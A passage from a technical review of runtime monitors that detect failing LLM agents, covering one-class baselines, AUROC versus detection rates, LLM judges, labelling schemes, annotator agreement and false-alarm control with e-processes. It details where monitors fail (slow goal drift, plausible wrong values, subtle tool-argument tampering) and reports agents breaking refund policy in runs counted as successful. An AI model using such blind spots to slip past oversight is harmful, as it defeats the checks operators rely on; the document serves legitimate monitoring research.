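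Moving from Qwen2.5 7B to its 3B version also reduced the monitor's performance to chance. Recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must match the exact conditions of the deployment, including the tools, the typical latency and the temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words).

The damage can be much smaller if the model stays the same. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a one-class monitor that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They collected the baseline at the minimum temperature, then raised the temperature to 0.7. On the new runs, the old baseline gave an AUROC of 0.793 and a fresh one gave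 0.814. However, AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks runs, so a change that raises all scores by the same amount leaves it intact but can push many healthy runs over the old threshold.

If the online shop switched to another model, its monitor would therefore be useless until someone had collected new runs and confirmed that they were healthy. This is also the period when the shop would know least about its agent's behaviour.

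### Good ranking, few detections

Dubey reports that the monitor's ranking transferred without retraining to two collections from other groups, with an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K and 0.779 on ATBench. This is hard to reconcile with the monitor's failure on Llama. Either Dubey used a new healthy baseline for each collection, or the failed runs in these collections differ from healthy runs in more obvious ways. *AgentForesight* (2026), which introduced AFTraj-2K, produced most of the collection's mathematics and coding failures by altering successful runs.

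At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K, no more than random flagging would. With its AUROC of 0.745, it would have caught about 24% at that false-alarm rate if the scores of healthy and failed runs had followed two bell curves of equal width.

A detector can score failed runs above most healthy ones and still catch none of them at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose that of 20 healthy runs, 15 score below 3 and five score above 6, while every failed run scores between 4 and 5. Each failed run then scores higher than 15 of the 20 healthy runs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. But a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one in 20 healthy runs, so the threshold must be above 6, and the detector misses every failed run.

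Short horizons can produce this pattern. A long or unusual healthy run can reach a high score by chance, while a failed run may end before its score climbs far. Most failed runs in AFTraj-2K ended within three steps of the onset, and Dubey had predicted from a horizon analysis that the monitor would do poorly on such data. An operator should therefore ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the team can tolerate, and use AUROC as an initial screen.

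AUROC can also be high because some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any steps, so its score could only reflect which tasks tend to fail. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, and 14 predictors that also used the agent's first five steps scored between 0.45 and 0.52. These were not one-class monitors, but the problem affects any test in which failed and healthy runs come from different tasks. Injecting failures largely avoids it, because the experimenter decides which runs fail.

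### Failures that nobody injected

Injected failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey collected 30 runs at a temperature of 0.9 without injecting failures, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped before it had finished, in three it invented a count, and in one it gave an answer that the retrieved text did not support.

The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC for all 11 failures was between 0.31 and 0.42 depending on the version, so failed runs tended to look more normal than healthy ones, possibly because an agent that stops early leaves fewer steps for surprise to build up. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, and flagging runs at random at that rate would also catch about one failure in three.

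Dubey fixed the analysis for a replication in advance and required at least ten hallucinations. The 55 new runs contained only two candidate hallucinations, so he makes no claim about detection. In another set of runs at temperature 0.2, the monitor caught 54% of the failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%).

In Naagarajan and Streif's data, too, most of the agents that failed simply stopped. They replayed 596 failed runs to find the step that had put the goal out of reach, and only 66 runs (11%) contained one. In the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. Such failures have no clear onset, so detection delay and horizon are hard to define, and a monitor that relies on evidence building up after the onset has none to use.

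The monitor misses slow goal drift for a different reason. If the allowance $k$ is 0.5 and each step of a gradual drift adds a surprise of 0.3, the sum stays at zero no matter how long the run continues. Of the methods Dubey tested, only a measure of whether the run remained consistent with itself detected slow drift at all, and only weakly.

Wrong values in the correct format are even harder to detect. If a tool reports the kettle's price as $83.00 instead of $38.00, the step still has the usual tool, format, length and latency, so nothing in the telemetry reveals the error. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as the shop's price list.

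### Comparison with an LLM judge

A verifier, or LLM judge, reads the text and could in principle notice failures that the statistics miss. Dubey first simulated a cascade in which the monitor decides when to call a judge. He assumed the judge would recognise 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. The cascade kept 83% of the detections that judging every step would have produced, using 8% as many judge calls.

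Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge he measured on real prompts, did worse than he had assumed. Its detection rate was 54.8% (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and its false-alarm rate was 5.2% (2% to 13%), and both of his assumed rates lay outside these intervals. When he repeated the simulation with the measured rates, the cascade still needed only 6% of the calls, but it kept just 43% of the detections instead of nearly all of them. He tested the cascade only on simulated telemetry, so the effect on real runs is unknown.

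The judge is strong on goal drift but recognised only 18% of the corrupted-content cases, where the monitor is strong. The monitor's advantage there comes mostly from the extra content features, since it did little better than the judge without them. A cascade uses these strengths badly because the judge checks only what the monitor has flagged, so it cannot catch a slow drift that the monitor misses. An operator could also send the judge a step at regular intervals, regardless of the monitor's score.

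A judge can also fail because the transcript does not show whether the task succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif gave complete τ-bench transcripts to Mistral-Small-24B, and it classified 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by its predicted probability of failure gave an AUROC of 0.433. On τ-bench, success depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. They tested only one judge with one prompt, but they cite a study of the benchmark's successor in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65.

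### Other monitors on public data

Naagarajan and Streif provide the closest comparison with Dubey's monitor. They record the agent's activations just before each action and compute

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over the steps of successful runs. The score of a run is its largest $z_t$. Unlike Dubey's monitor, this one predicts nothing and accumulates nothing. The main test contained 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded.

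| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool transitions unseen in successful runs, plus repeats of the same tool | 0.619 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 |

Counting the steps ranked the runs better than every signal except the activations. The activations' AUROC falls to 0.679 after correcting for run length, so they partly reflect length too. Their AUROC was 0.624 in a subset of runs where no tool had returned an error. These results support Dubey's concession that activations beat telemetry for anyone who has the weights, though they beat a simple step count only modestly.

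The weak result for text depends on which model plays the customer. With the agent's settings unchanged, the text embedding scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local Qwen model did. The activations scored 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with Qwen. A monitor based on the conversation text may therefore need a new baseline when the users change, even if the agent stays the same.

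On a smaller set of 165 runs, a monitor combining activations, text and tool errors caught 58% of the failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, 63% at 10% and 71% at 20%. Only 21 of these runs were healthy, so the false-alarm rates are rough estimates. The agent also failed far more often than any deployed system would. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with 63% detection and 10% false alarms finds about 32 of them and flags 95 healthy runs, so a quarter of its alarms are correct. If ten of 1,000 fail, about 6% of its alarms are correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

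Healthy runs can also help to locate a fault after a run has failed. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 successful runs to reconstruct the path that an agent's activations take through a run. In a failed run, the method treats the steps with the largest reconstruction error as the likely location of the fault. The abstract reports F1 scores 20% higher than those of prompted language models on failures from the same benchmark as the training runs, and 7% higher on failures from another. But the method starts from runs already known to have failed, so it has no false-alarm rate for healthy runs, and neither do Advani's tests on outside collections. It also places each step relative to the end of the run, which isn't known while the run is in progress, so that part of the design would have to change for online use.

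In the broadest comparison, one-class methods did much worse than methods that learn from labelled failures. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solve escape-room puzzles. The teams used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are much stronger than Dubey's. The detectors classified 17,180 single actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The best one-class detector, which models the actions as a graph, reached an AUROC of 0.70, and another graph-based one reached 0.42. The best detector trained on labelled errors reached 0.88.

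In this benchmark, one-class detectors were often worse at detecting errors that ruined a puzzle than errors in puzzles that the team still solved. When one error led to others, most types of detector were slightly worse at catching the first error than similar errors that occurred alone, while errors in the middle of the chain were usually easier to catch. A monitor that follows this pattern raises its alarm after the first error has already led to others.

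*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) found no such gap. Its one-class detector, which draws a tight boundary around healthy runs, performed about as well as a classifier trained on labelled failures. As Ma and colleagues point out, the data are not public, so other groups can't check whether the failures were just easier to detect. Both detectors missed a few failures that closely resembled healthy runs.

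## What labelled runs are needed, and what must the labels say?

The best detector in MAADBench learned from labelled errors, but some kinds of label take far more work to produce than others. The table shows what four kinds of label would record about the customer support run.

| Labels | Entry for the support run | What a monitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs only | none, since the run stays out of the training data | which steps are unusual |
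| Outcome | failed | which partial runs tend to end in failure |
| Onset | failed, onset at step 6 | when a run goes wrong |
| Every step | steps 1 to 6 correct, steps 7 to 10 wrong | which actions are wrong, including errors the agent later corrects |

The onset here is the first timeout. The agent's own first mistake, a retry without checking the order, came one step later.

### Healthy runs and outcome labels

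Even a corpus of healthy runs needs some labelling, because someone has to confirm that each run was healthy. But the corpus can be small. Dubey's monitor requires at least 15 healthy runs, while Advani trained on 5,752.

An outcome label records whether a run succeeded or failed, and a benchmark's automatic check can often supply it. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such labels for 62,227 recorded runs from four benchmarks. The runs cover 17 agent programs and 39 models. The monitor turns the text of each step into weighted word counts and assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network then updates the estimated risk of failure.

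Training needs a target for every step, which the method derives from the outcome. In a failed run of $T$ steps, step $t$ counts as positive if

$$T - t \le H,$$

where $H$ is a warning window chosen in advance. All other steps count as negative, as do all steps of successful runs. With $H = 3$, steps 7 to 10 of the support run would be positive, while step 6, the onset, would be negative. With an unlimited window, all ten steps would be positive, even the reading of the ticket. The monitor therefore learns how close a run is to a failed ending, which is not the same as when the failure began.

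The next table shows the results when Huang and colleagues aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. The last column gives the average share of a failed run remaining when the alarm came, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Runs | Window | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 6,047 | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
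| | | unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 10,832 | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| | | unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 10,951 | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| | | unlimited | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 34,397 | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| | | unlimited | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The short window often leaves little time to act. WebArena runs average nine steps, so 3.5% of a run is less than one step. The unlimited window gives much earlier warnings, but some may reflect the task's difficulty rather than the agent's actions. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, and TerminalBench has about 386 runs for each of its 89 tasks, so a monitor could learn which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or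 agents.

They also tested older methods on the same runs, including three that learn only from successful runs. The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the three-step window. The first row shows the share of positive steps, which is the score a detector would get by guessing at random.

| Detector | Training labels | Input | WebArena | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
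| Random guessing | – | – | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| LogBERT | successful runs only | event codes | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| DeepLog | successful runs only | event codes | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis | successful runs only | event codes | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | outcomes | event codes | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| PrefixGuard | outcomes | text of each step | 0.84 | 0.70 |

On WebArena, outcome labels helped little unless the monitor also had the text. On τ²-Bench, the labels made more difference than the text did. The comparison is rough because the methods also differ in other ways, and it includes no detector that reads the text but learns only from successful runs.

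An outcome label can also hide misconduct. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five rules of the shop's policy, such as the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on these outcomes would learn to accept such violations. In the support run, a check that looked only at whether the ticket was closed would likewise count the $380.00 credit as a success.

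### Finding the steps that matter

Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure creates many misleading labels. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure, using 100 failed runs from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets contain LLM agents, which use everyday apps in AppWorld and do household tasks in a text simulation in ALFWorld. On average, the three models rated 11.3% of turns in AppWorld and 9.5% in ALFWorld as highly relevant. The first such turn came 63% of the way through the run in AppWorld and 69% in ALFWorld. The models rated the turns with knowledge of the whole run, so the ratings don't show that an earlier warning was impossible.

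Baidya and colleagues use a method called multiple instance learning to find the relevant turns from outcome labels alone. A network gives each turn $k$ a risk score $s_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $\pi_k$. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction for the whole run is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_k s_k.$$

Training adjusts the scores and weights until $r$ matches the outcomes. In the support run, the network might give steps 8 and 9 each a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.9. If the other steps share the remaining weight and each score 0.1, the prediction is 0.74, and the ordinary early steps contribute at most 0.02 of it.

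These weights depend on the complete run, so a second network learns to estimate them from the steps so far. The final monitor combines the ten largest contributions with a simpler predictor that does treat every partial run as an example of the full run's outcome.

With a fixed threshold, this raised the best accuracy from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld. The gain was about 11 to 12 percentage points on two sets of customer service and appointment dialogues. A learned rule for when to raise the alarm brought AppWorld to 78.8% and left ALFWorld at 94.3%. The best LLM judge reached 78.5% on AppWorld and 96.6% on ALFWorld. But judging one AppWorld turn with GPT-5.2 costs about 3 cents, over a thousand times as much as using the trained monitor.

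The monitor was trained on 3,150 runs for AppWorld and 9,594 for ALFWorld, and tested on tasks from separate splits. The results are therefore better evidence of performance on new tasks than PrefixGuard's, although the same models produced the training and test runs. The smallest dataset, persuasion dialogues, had 813 training examples, and its 102 test dialogues are too few for a precise result. Accuracy weights false alarms and missed failures equally, so the accuracy figures don't show how many healthy runs the monitor would interrupt.

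### Labels for the onset

Onset labels make it possible to train a monitor on the moment a run goes wrong. *AgentForesight* does this with AFTraj-2K, a corpus of about 2,300 runs in which teams of agents work on mathematics, coding and open-ended tasks.

The researchers made some of the failed runs by replacing one step of a successful run with a faulty one and letting the agents continue. They knew the onset because they had inserted the fault, and they kept the altered run only if the task then failed. The other runs had failed naturally. For these, the researchers used several LLM calls to propose a decisive step and others to check four conditions: that the step contained an error, that the error was substantive, that it decided the outcome, and that no earlier error had done so. They used the step as a label only if a majority of the checks confirmed all four conditions.

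The researchers then built pairs of partial runs. One stops just before the error, and the correct answer is to continue. The other includes the error, and the correct answer is to raise an alarm. Without training on such pairs first, the model learned to call every partial run safe. The finished monitor, based on Qwen2.5 7B, scored up to 19.9% higher at naming the exact step than the best commercial model tested, and its answers were on average a third as far from the labelled step. But LLMs labelled the natural failures, so part of this score measures agreement with other LLMs.

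"Onset" is also hard to define. *AgentForesight* defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, but also describes it as an error from which no continuation can recover. In the support run, the first description gives step 7, because calling get_order there would have put the agent back on course. The second gives step 9, because the agent could still have avoided the wrong credit by checking the order at that step. If the onset is instead the first timeout, it is step 6. Under these three definitions, an alarm at step 8 would be one step late, one step early and two steps late, respectively.

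*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) labels the start of a failure as the first critical error that the agent does not correct. Earlier steps count as healthy even though the run failed.

*TrajAD* creates every anomaly, so no one has to search for its onset. It starts from 34,436 expert runs that passed an automatic check. A language model alters one step and writes a continuation consistent with the error. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, which were paired with their originals for a total of 63,484. A third of the anomalies are outright failures, a third contain loops or detours, and in the rest the agent continues although the task is impossible or already finished. The last two kinds matter because an agent can waste many steps and still produce the right result.

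People reviewed 500 of the labels and agreed with 96.2% of the anomaly types and 94.5% of the locations. They were checking existing labels, which is easier than finding the faulty step unaided.

After fine-tuning on this corpus, the small model Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 0.82 and misclassified about one run in six in a test with equal numbers of healthy and anomalous runs. It also named the correct step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, while four models without this training did so in less than 10%. When the training data contained no household tasks, F1 on those tasks was still 0.83, but the share of correctly located errors fell from 53% to 38%. Locating an error therefore seems to depend more on training data from the same domain than detecting one does.

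More data did not always help. F1 peaked at 0.85 with 50,000 runs and fell to 0.82 with the full set. The tests used complete runs, so they don't show how soon the model would catch an error during a run.

### Labels for every step

Step labels can mark several errors in one run and distinguish a lasting failure from a mistake the agent repairs. Ma and colleagues needed such labels for all 17,180 actions in their benchmark to study how one error leads to others.

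Labelling every step takes more work as runs get longer. The TerminalBench corpus needs 34,397 outcome labels, but its runs average 36.9 steps, so step labels would require about 1.27 million decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 10,000 hours of work. A less laborious plan is to collect outcomes for all runs, mark the onset in a sample of failures, and label every step only in runs where the errors and repairs are of interest.

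### Do injected failures resemble natural ones?

Injection gives a precise onset with little effort, but it can change the run in other ways besides adding a mistake. In *TrajAD*'s corpus, the healthy runs are originals, while a language model wrote the later part of each anomalous run, including the tool results. A monitor could learn to recognise the change in writing style instead of the mistake. In the paper's early tests, models named the correct step about 71.5% of the time, but often without identifying what was wrong with it. This may be a sign of such a shortcut, but the preference for placing errors in the middle of a run could also explain it. A useful control would be to have the same language model rewrite healthy runs without adding an error. If the monitor flagged these too, it would be detecting the rewriting.

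The rules for selecting runs can also make a corpus unrealistic. AFTraj-2K excludes altered runs in which the agents recovered and successful runs that contain any invalid tool call. In real use, healthy agents make invalid calls and repair them. A monitor trained without examples of harmless invalid calls might treat every invalid call as the start of a failure.

Natural failures often lack the sudden error that injection creates. Most failed agents in Naagarajan and Streif's data simply stopped, and Dubey's monitor ranked natural failures below healthy runs. These results come from different agents and detectors, so they don't isolate the effect of injection. They are still a strong reason to test any monitor on natural failures before relying on it.

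*AgentForesight* offers some evidence that training on a mixture can transfer. Its monitor also outperformed the commercial models on Who&When, a separate collection from another group. But that collection contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to measure how often the monitor would interrupt a healthy run.

Injected failures are therefore most useful for checking whether a monitor responds to a known fault and how quickly. Estimating how many failures it will catch in deployment requires natural runs. If a corpus contains both, evaluators should report the results for each separately.

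### New tasks and familiar ones

Zavrak shows how much a detector's score can depend on how the data is split between training and testing. He trained detectors to tell attacked sessions from benign ones, using one label per session. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. Most of the attacks altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls.

Each session becomes a graph in which every tool call is a node. Links join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where the result of one reappears in the arguments of the other. Each node holds either metadata (the tool's name, the response length and a code for the arguments) or embeddings of the text. A graph neural network combines the information from linked calls and classifies the session.

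| Input to the graph network | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text | 0.891 | 0.992 |

A random split puts sessions of the same task in both the training and the test data. The network can then learn which tools and argument codes accompany attacks on a particular task. That knowledge doesn't help on new tasks, where the AUROC on metadata falls by 0.258. With text, the drop is only 0.101, presumably because some signs of tampering are similar across tasks.

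Even the result for unseen tasks is imprecise. The metadata figure had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three repetitions, each testing about 16 tasks. The paper also attributes the 0.640 to two different graph networks in different tables. The conclusion that text helps holds either way, since every network tested with text scored at least 0.89.

The graph added little, since the best graph network reached 0.917 and a network that ignored the links reached 0.896. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.975 when given the average and maximum of the text embeddings in each session. It detected 93% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7% of benign sessions. A random forest, another tree method, reached 0.974. For this dataset, an operator would do better to log the text and use a standard classifier than to build a graph network.

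The 0.975 result may not generalise. All attacked sessions came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the benign sessions came from eight, so a classifier that reads text could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found no sign that metadata identified the model, but he could not rule out that the text did. On ATBench, a second collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

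Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. One of the graph networks caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely alters the embedding. The wrong amount in the support run, $380.00 instead of $38.00, might be just as hard to detect this way.

Zavrak also varied the number of training labels and tested the text-based graph network on unseen tasks. Its AUROC was 0.800 with 10% of the labels (roughly 350 sessions) and 0.944 with all of them. Training it on benign sessions first and then on the same 10% gave only 0.686, so benign sessions did not replace labelled attacks here.

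All these detectors classify finished sessions. To stop an attack, they would have to work on partial sessions, which Zavrak did not test.

Two earlier results that Zavrak cites show why a single percentage is a poor guide. He reports that XGBoost detected up to 98% of silent failures from 16 features of each run, but that figure is hard to use without the false-alarm rate. In the earlier study of silent failures, a one-class detector did about as well, so labels may have added little there. He also reports that another supervised detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of attacks that unfold over time, raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data, which would make a detector unusable however many attacks it caught.

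### How far annotators agree

More labels help only if they are reliable. Raw agreement can be misleading because annotators sometimes choose the same label by chance. A common correction is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance in a similar way.

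Modgil asked three annotators to mark the steps at which they would have intervened in an agent's run. Their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.047). Annotators in other studies answered different questions and agreed more.

| Question | Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent succeed? | 3 people | 100 runs | kappa 0.78 |
| Should the agent act or hold back? | 3 people | 156 scenarios | alpha 0.54 |
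| Should it act, ask, request permission or refuse? | 3 people | the same 156 scenarios | alpha 0.44 |
| How relevant was each turn to the failure? | 3 LLMs | 500 failed runs | kappa 0.32 to 0.45 |
| What type of failure was it? | 2 LLMs | 6 sets of tasks | kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
| At which steps should someone intervene? | 3 people | 1 run | alpha 0.05 |

The first row comes from *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the next two from *DelegationBench* (2026), the fourth from Baidya and colleagues, and the fifth from *BenchTrace* (2026). The studies use different material and measures, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, people agreed well on whether a run had succeeded but hardly at all on when to step in.

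Part of the low value for timing may come from the way these measures treat rare events. Suppose two annotators each mark two of 40 steps, and each mark is one step away from one of the other annotator's. They agree on 36 steps, or 90%. Expected chance agreement is 90.5%, because both leave most steps unmarked, so Cohen's kappa is slightly negative. Yet the annotators may have noticed the same problems one step apart. To allow for this, evaluators can count labels within one or two steps of each other as a match, provided they set the tolerance before looking at the results.

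The question also asks annotators to judge both whether something is wrong and whether it justifies an interruption. A cautious annotator might stop the support agent at the first timeout, while another might wait until it tried to issue the credit, though both could agree that the timeouts began at step 6. It is therefore better to label observable events first and record the preferred moment of intervention separately.

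LLM annotators reduce the cost of labelling, but their labels are not always reliable. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLMs with the majority vote of three people on 200 samples from coding agents. The LLMs agreed strongly with the majority on specific questions, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed all its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for the names of failures, but these measure agreement between a person and an LLM, so they can't establish that two people would use the names in the same way.

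### A specification for a labelled corpus

A corpus for testing runtime monitors should keep the facts about a run separate from the judgements about it. A complete record for the support run would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task identity | refund for an item damaged on arrival |
| Agent version | exact model, prompt, tool definitions, agent program and temperature |
| Steps | every call in order, with time, arguments, complete result and error |
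| Outcome | failed; $380.00 credit on a $38.00 order |
| Onset | step 6, first timeout; step 7, first unchecked retry; step 9, wrong credit |
| Failure type | tool fault, followed by a missing check and a wrong amount |
| Origin | natural, or injected at a stated step by a stated method |
| Annotations | each annotator's label and the final decision |

The onset needs three entries because each suits a different test. A detector of tool faults should respond at step 6, while a detector of agent errors has no error to detect until step 7. If the corpus recorded only one onset, users could not tell which delay they were measuring.

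The log must include the complete results of tool calls because the agent's mistake may be visible only there. Without them, an annotator could not compare the credit with the price of the order. Consistent substitutes can replace sensitive details, so that the same customer or order remains recognisable throughout a run. The log must also give the exact version of the agent, since a baseline from one model can fail on another.

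All runs of one task should be on the same side of the training/test split. An altered run must also stay with its original, or the test set will contain a near copy of a training example. Both rules should cover the calibration set too. If the monitor will have to handle new models, a second test should hold out whole agent versions.

The test set needs enough failures to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. With 100 independent failed runs and a detection rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points; with 25 runs, it is about 20. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so 100 failures from five tasks provide less evidence about new tasks than 100 failures from 50 tasks. Setting the alarm threshold also requires a minimum number of healthy runs.

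## How can the rate of false alarms be controlled?

The false-alarm rate an operator can accept depends on how rarely the agent fails. Dubey's monitor caught 54% of the failures in one small set of runs and flagged 17% of the healthy ones. If 10 of 10,000 runs failed, a monitor with these rates would raise about 5 true alarms and 1,700 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would still leave about 100 false alarms for 5 true ones, even if the stricter threshold missed no more failures.

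| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms if the monitor catches 54% | Correct alarms if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,698 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 52% | 67% |

Perfect detection would increase the share of alarms that are correct by less than a factor of two in every row. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases that share about sevenfold.

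When healthy cases far outnumber the events a detector looks for, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of its alarms false. People who judge a detector by its accuracy tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the point to computer security, using a hypothetical small network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At one in 1,000, only 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop responding. The traffic figures were assumptions, but the same calculation applies to any rare event.

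Agents fail often in benchmarks, so a smaller share of alarms are false there than would be if failures were rare. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer and failed 71 of 361 tasks. Their alarm caught 42.3% of the failures and flagged 6.6% of the successful runs, so about 61% of its alarms were correct. At the same rates, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct if only one run in 1,000 failed.

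The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for 10% false alarms and stopped every flagged run, the share of solved tasks fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. In another test, they reran the flagged tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, supervising and able to correct the agent. The share of solved tasks rose to 84.5%, even though the alarm had flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs.

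### One look and many looks

A threshold chosen for checking a run once will produce too many false alarms if the run is checked after every step, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a verifier scores 5% of healthy runs below the threshold at any given step, and scores are independent across steps, about 40% of healthy ten-step runs will fall below it at least once. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the rate is usually lower, but it is still above 5% unless the same runs score low at every step.

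One remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the checks and use a stricter threshold at each. This works if the operator knows the maximum number of steps, but the thresholds are stricter than necessary when successive scores contain much the same information.

Calibrating the verifier in the usual sense, so that 70% of the runs with a score of 0.7 succeed, doesn't help either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which each run is checked only once. Of 10,000 runs, 9,900 get a score of 0.005 and 100 get a score of 0.5. Both scores are accurate, so about 50 runs in each group succeed. An operator who wants at most 1% false alarms might flag every run with a success probability below 1%. That flags the whole first group, which contains about half of all successful runs, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%. The score is the probability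 that a run succeeds given the evidence, whereas the false-alarm rate is the probability that a successful run is flagged, and the two differ greatly when one outcome is rare.

### Betting against a healthy agent

An e-process allows the data to be checked any number of times. One can picture it as the money of a gambler who bets at each step that the agent is broken. In the tool-error example, 10% of calls fail if the agent is healthy and 40% fail if it is broken. The gambler starts with \$1. Each failed call multiplies her money by 4, and each successful call multiplies it by 2/3. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. If the agent is healthy, they average 1, so the bet is fair.

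When every bet is fair and she can't go into debt, no rule for when to stop can give her more than \$1 on average. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has \$20. If healthy agents let her get there with a probability above 5%, the plan would be worth more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ dollar on average, which is impossible. At most 5% of healthy runs can therefore ever reach \$20, no matter how long they last. Writing $M_t$ for her money after step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the tolerated false-alarm rate, the general rule is

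$$P\bigl(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator raises an alarm when the money reaches $1/\alpha$.

In the customer support run, the five successful calls reduce the money to \$0.13. The three timeouts then raise it to \$0.53, \$2.11 and \$8.43. It never reaches the \$20 alarm threshold. An operator who tolerates 20% false alarms would set the threshold at \$5 and get an alarm at step 8.

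CUSUM would have discarded the five early losses. The e-process keeps them, so it can limit the probability of a false alarm in a run of any length, whereas CUSUM controls the mean time to false alarm. However, after a long healthy stretch the gambler has almost no money left, so she detects a late fault slowly. Page's reset removes this problem in CUSUM. The gambler can reduce it by holding back part of her first dollar and starting to bet with it later, which keeps the game fair.

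The guarantee requires the correct error rate for a healthy agent. If 15% of a healthy agent's calls fail instead of the assumed 10%, the money grows by an average of 17% per step, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use such a bet to decide when to stop an agent. Their monitor produces $X_t = 1$ at a suspicious step and 0 otherwise, for example when the agent repeats an earlier action and the call fails. The money after step $t$ is

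$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

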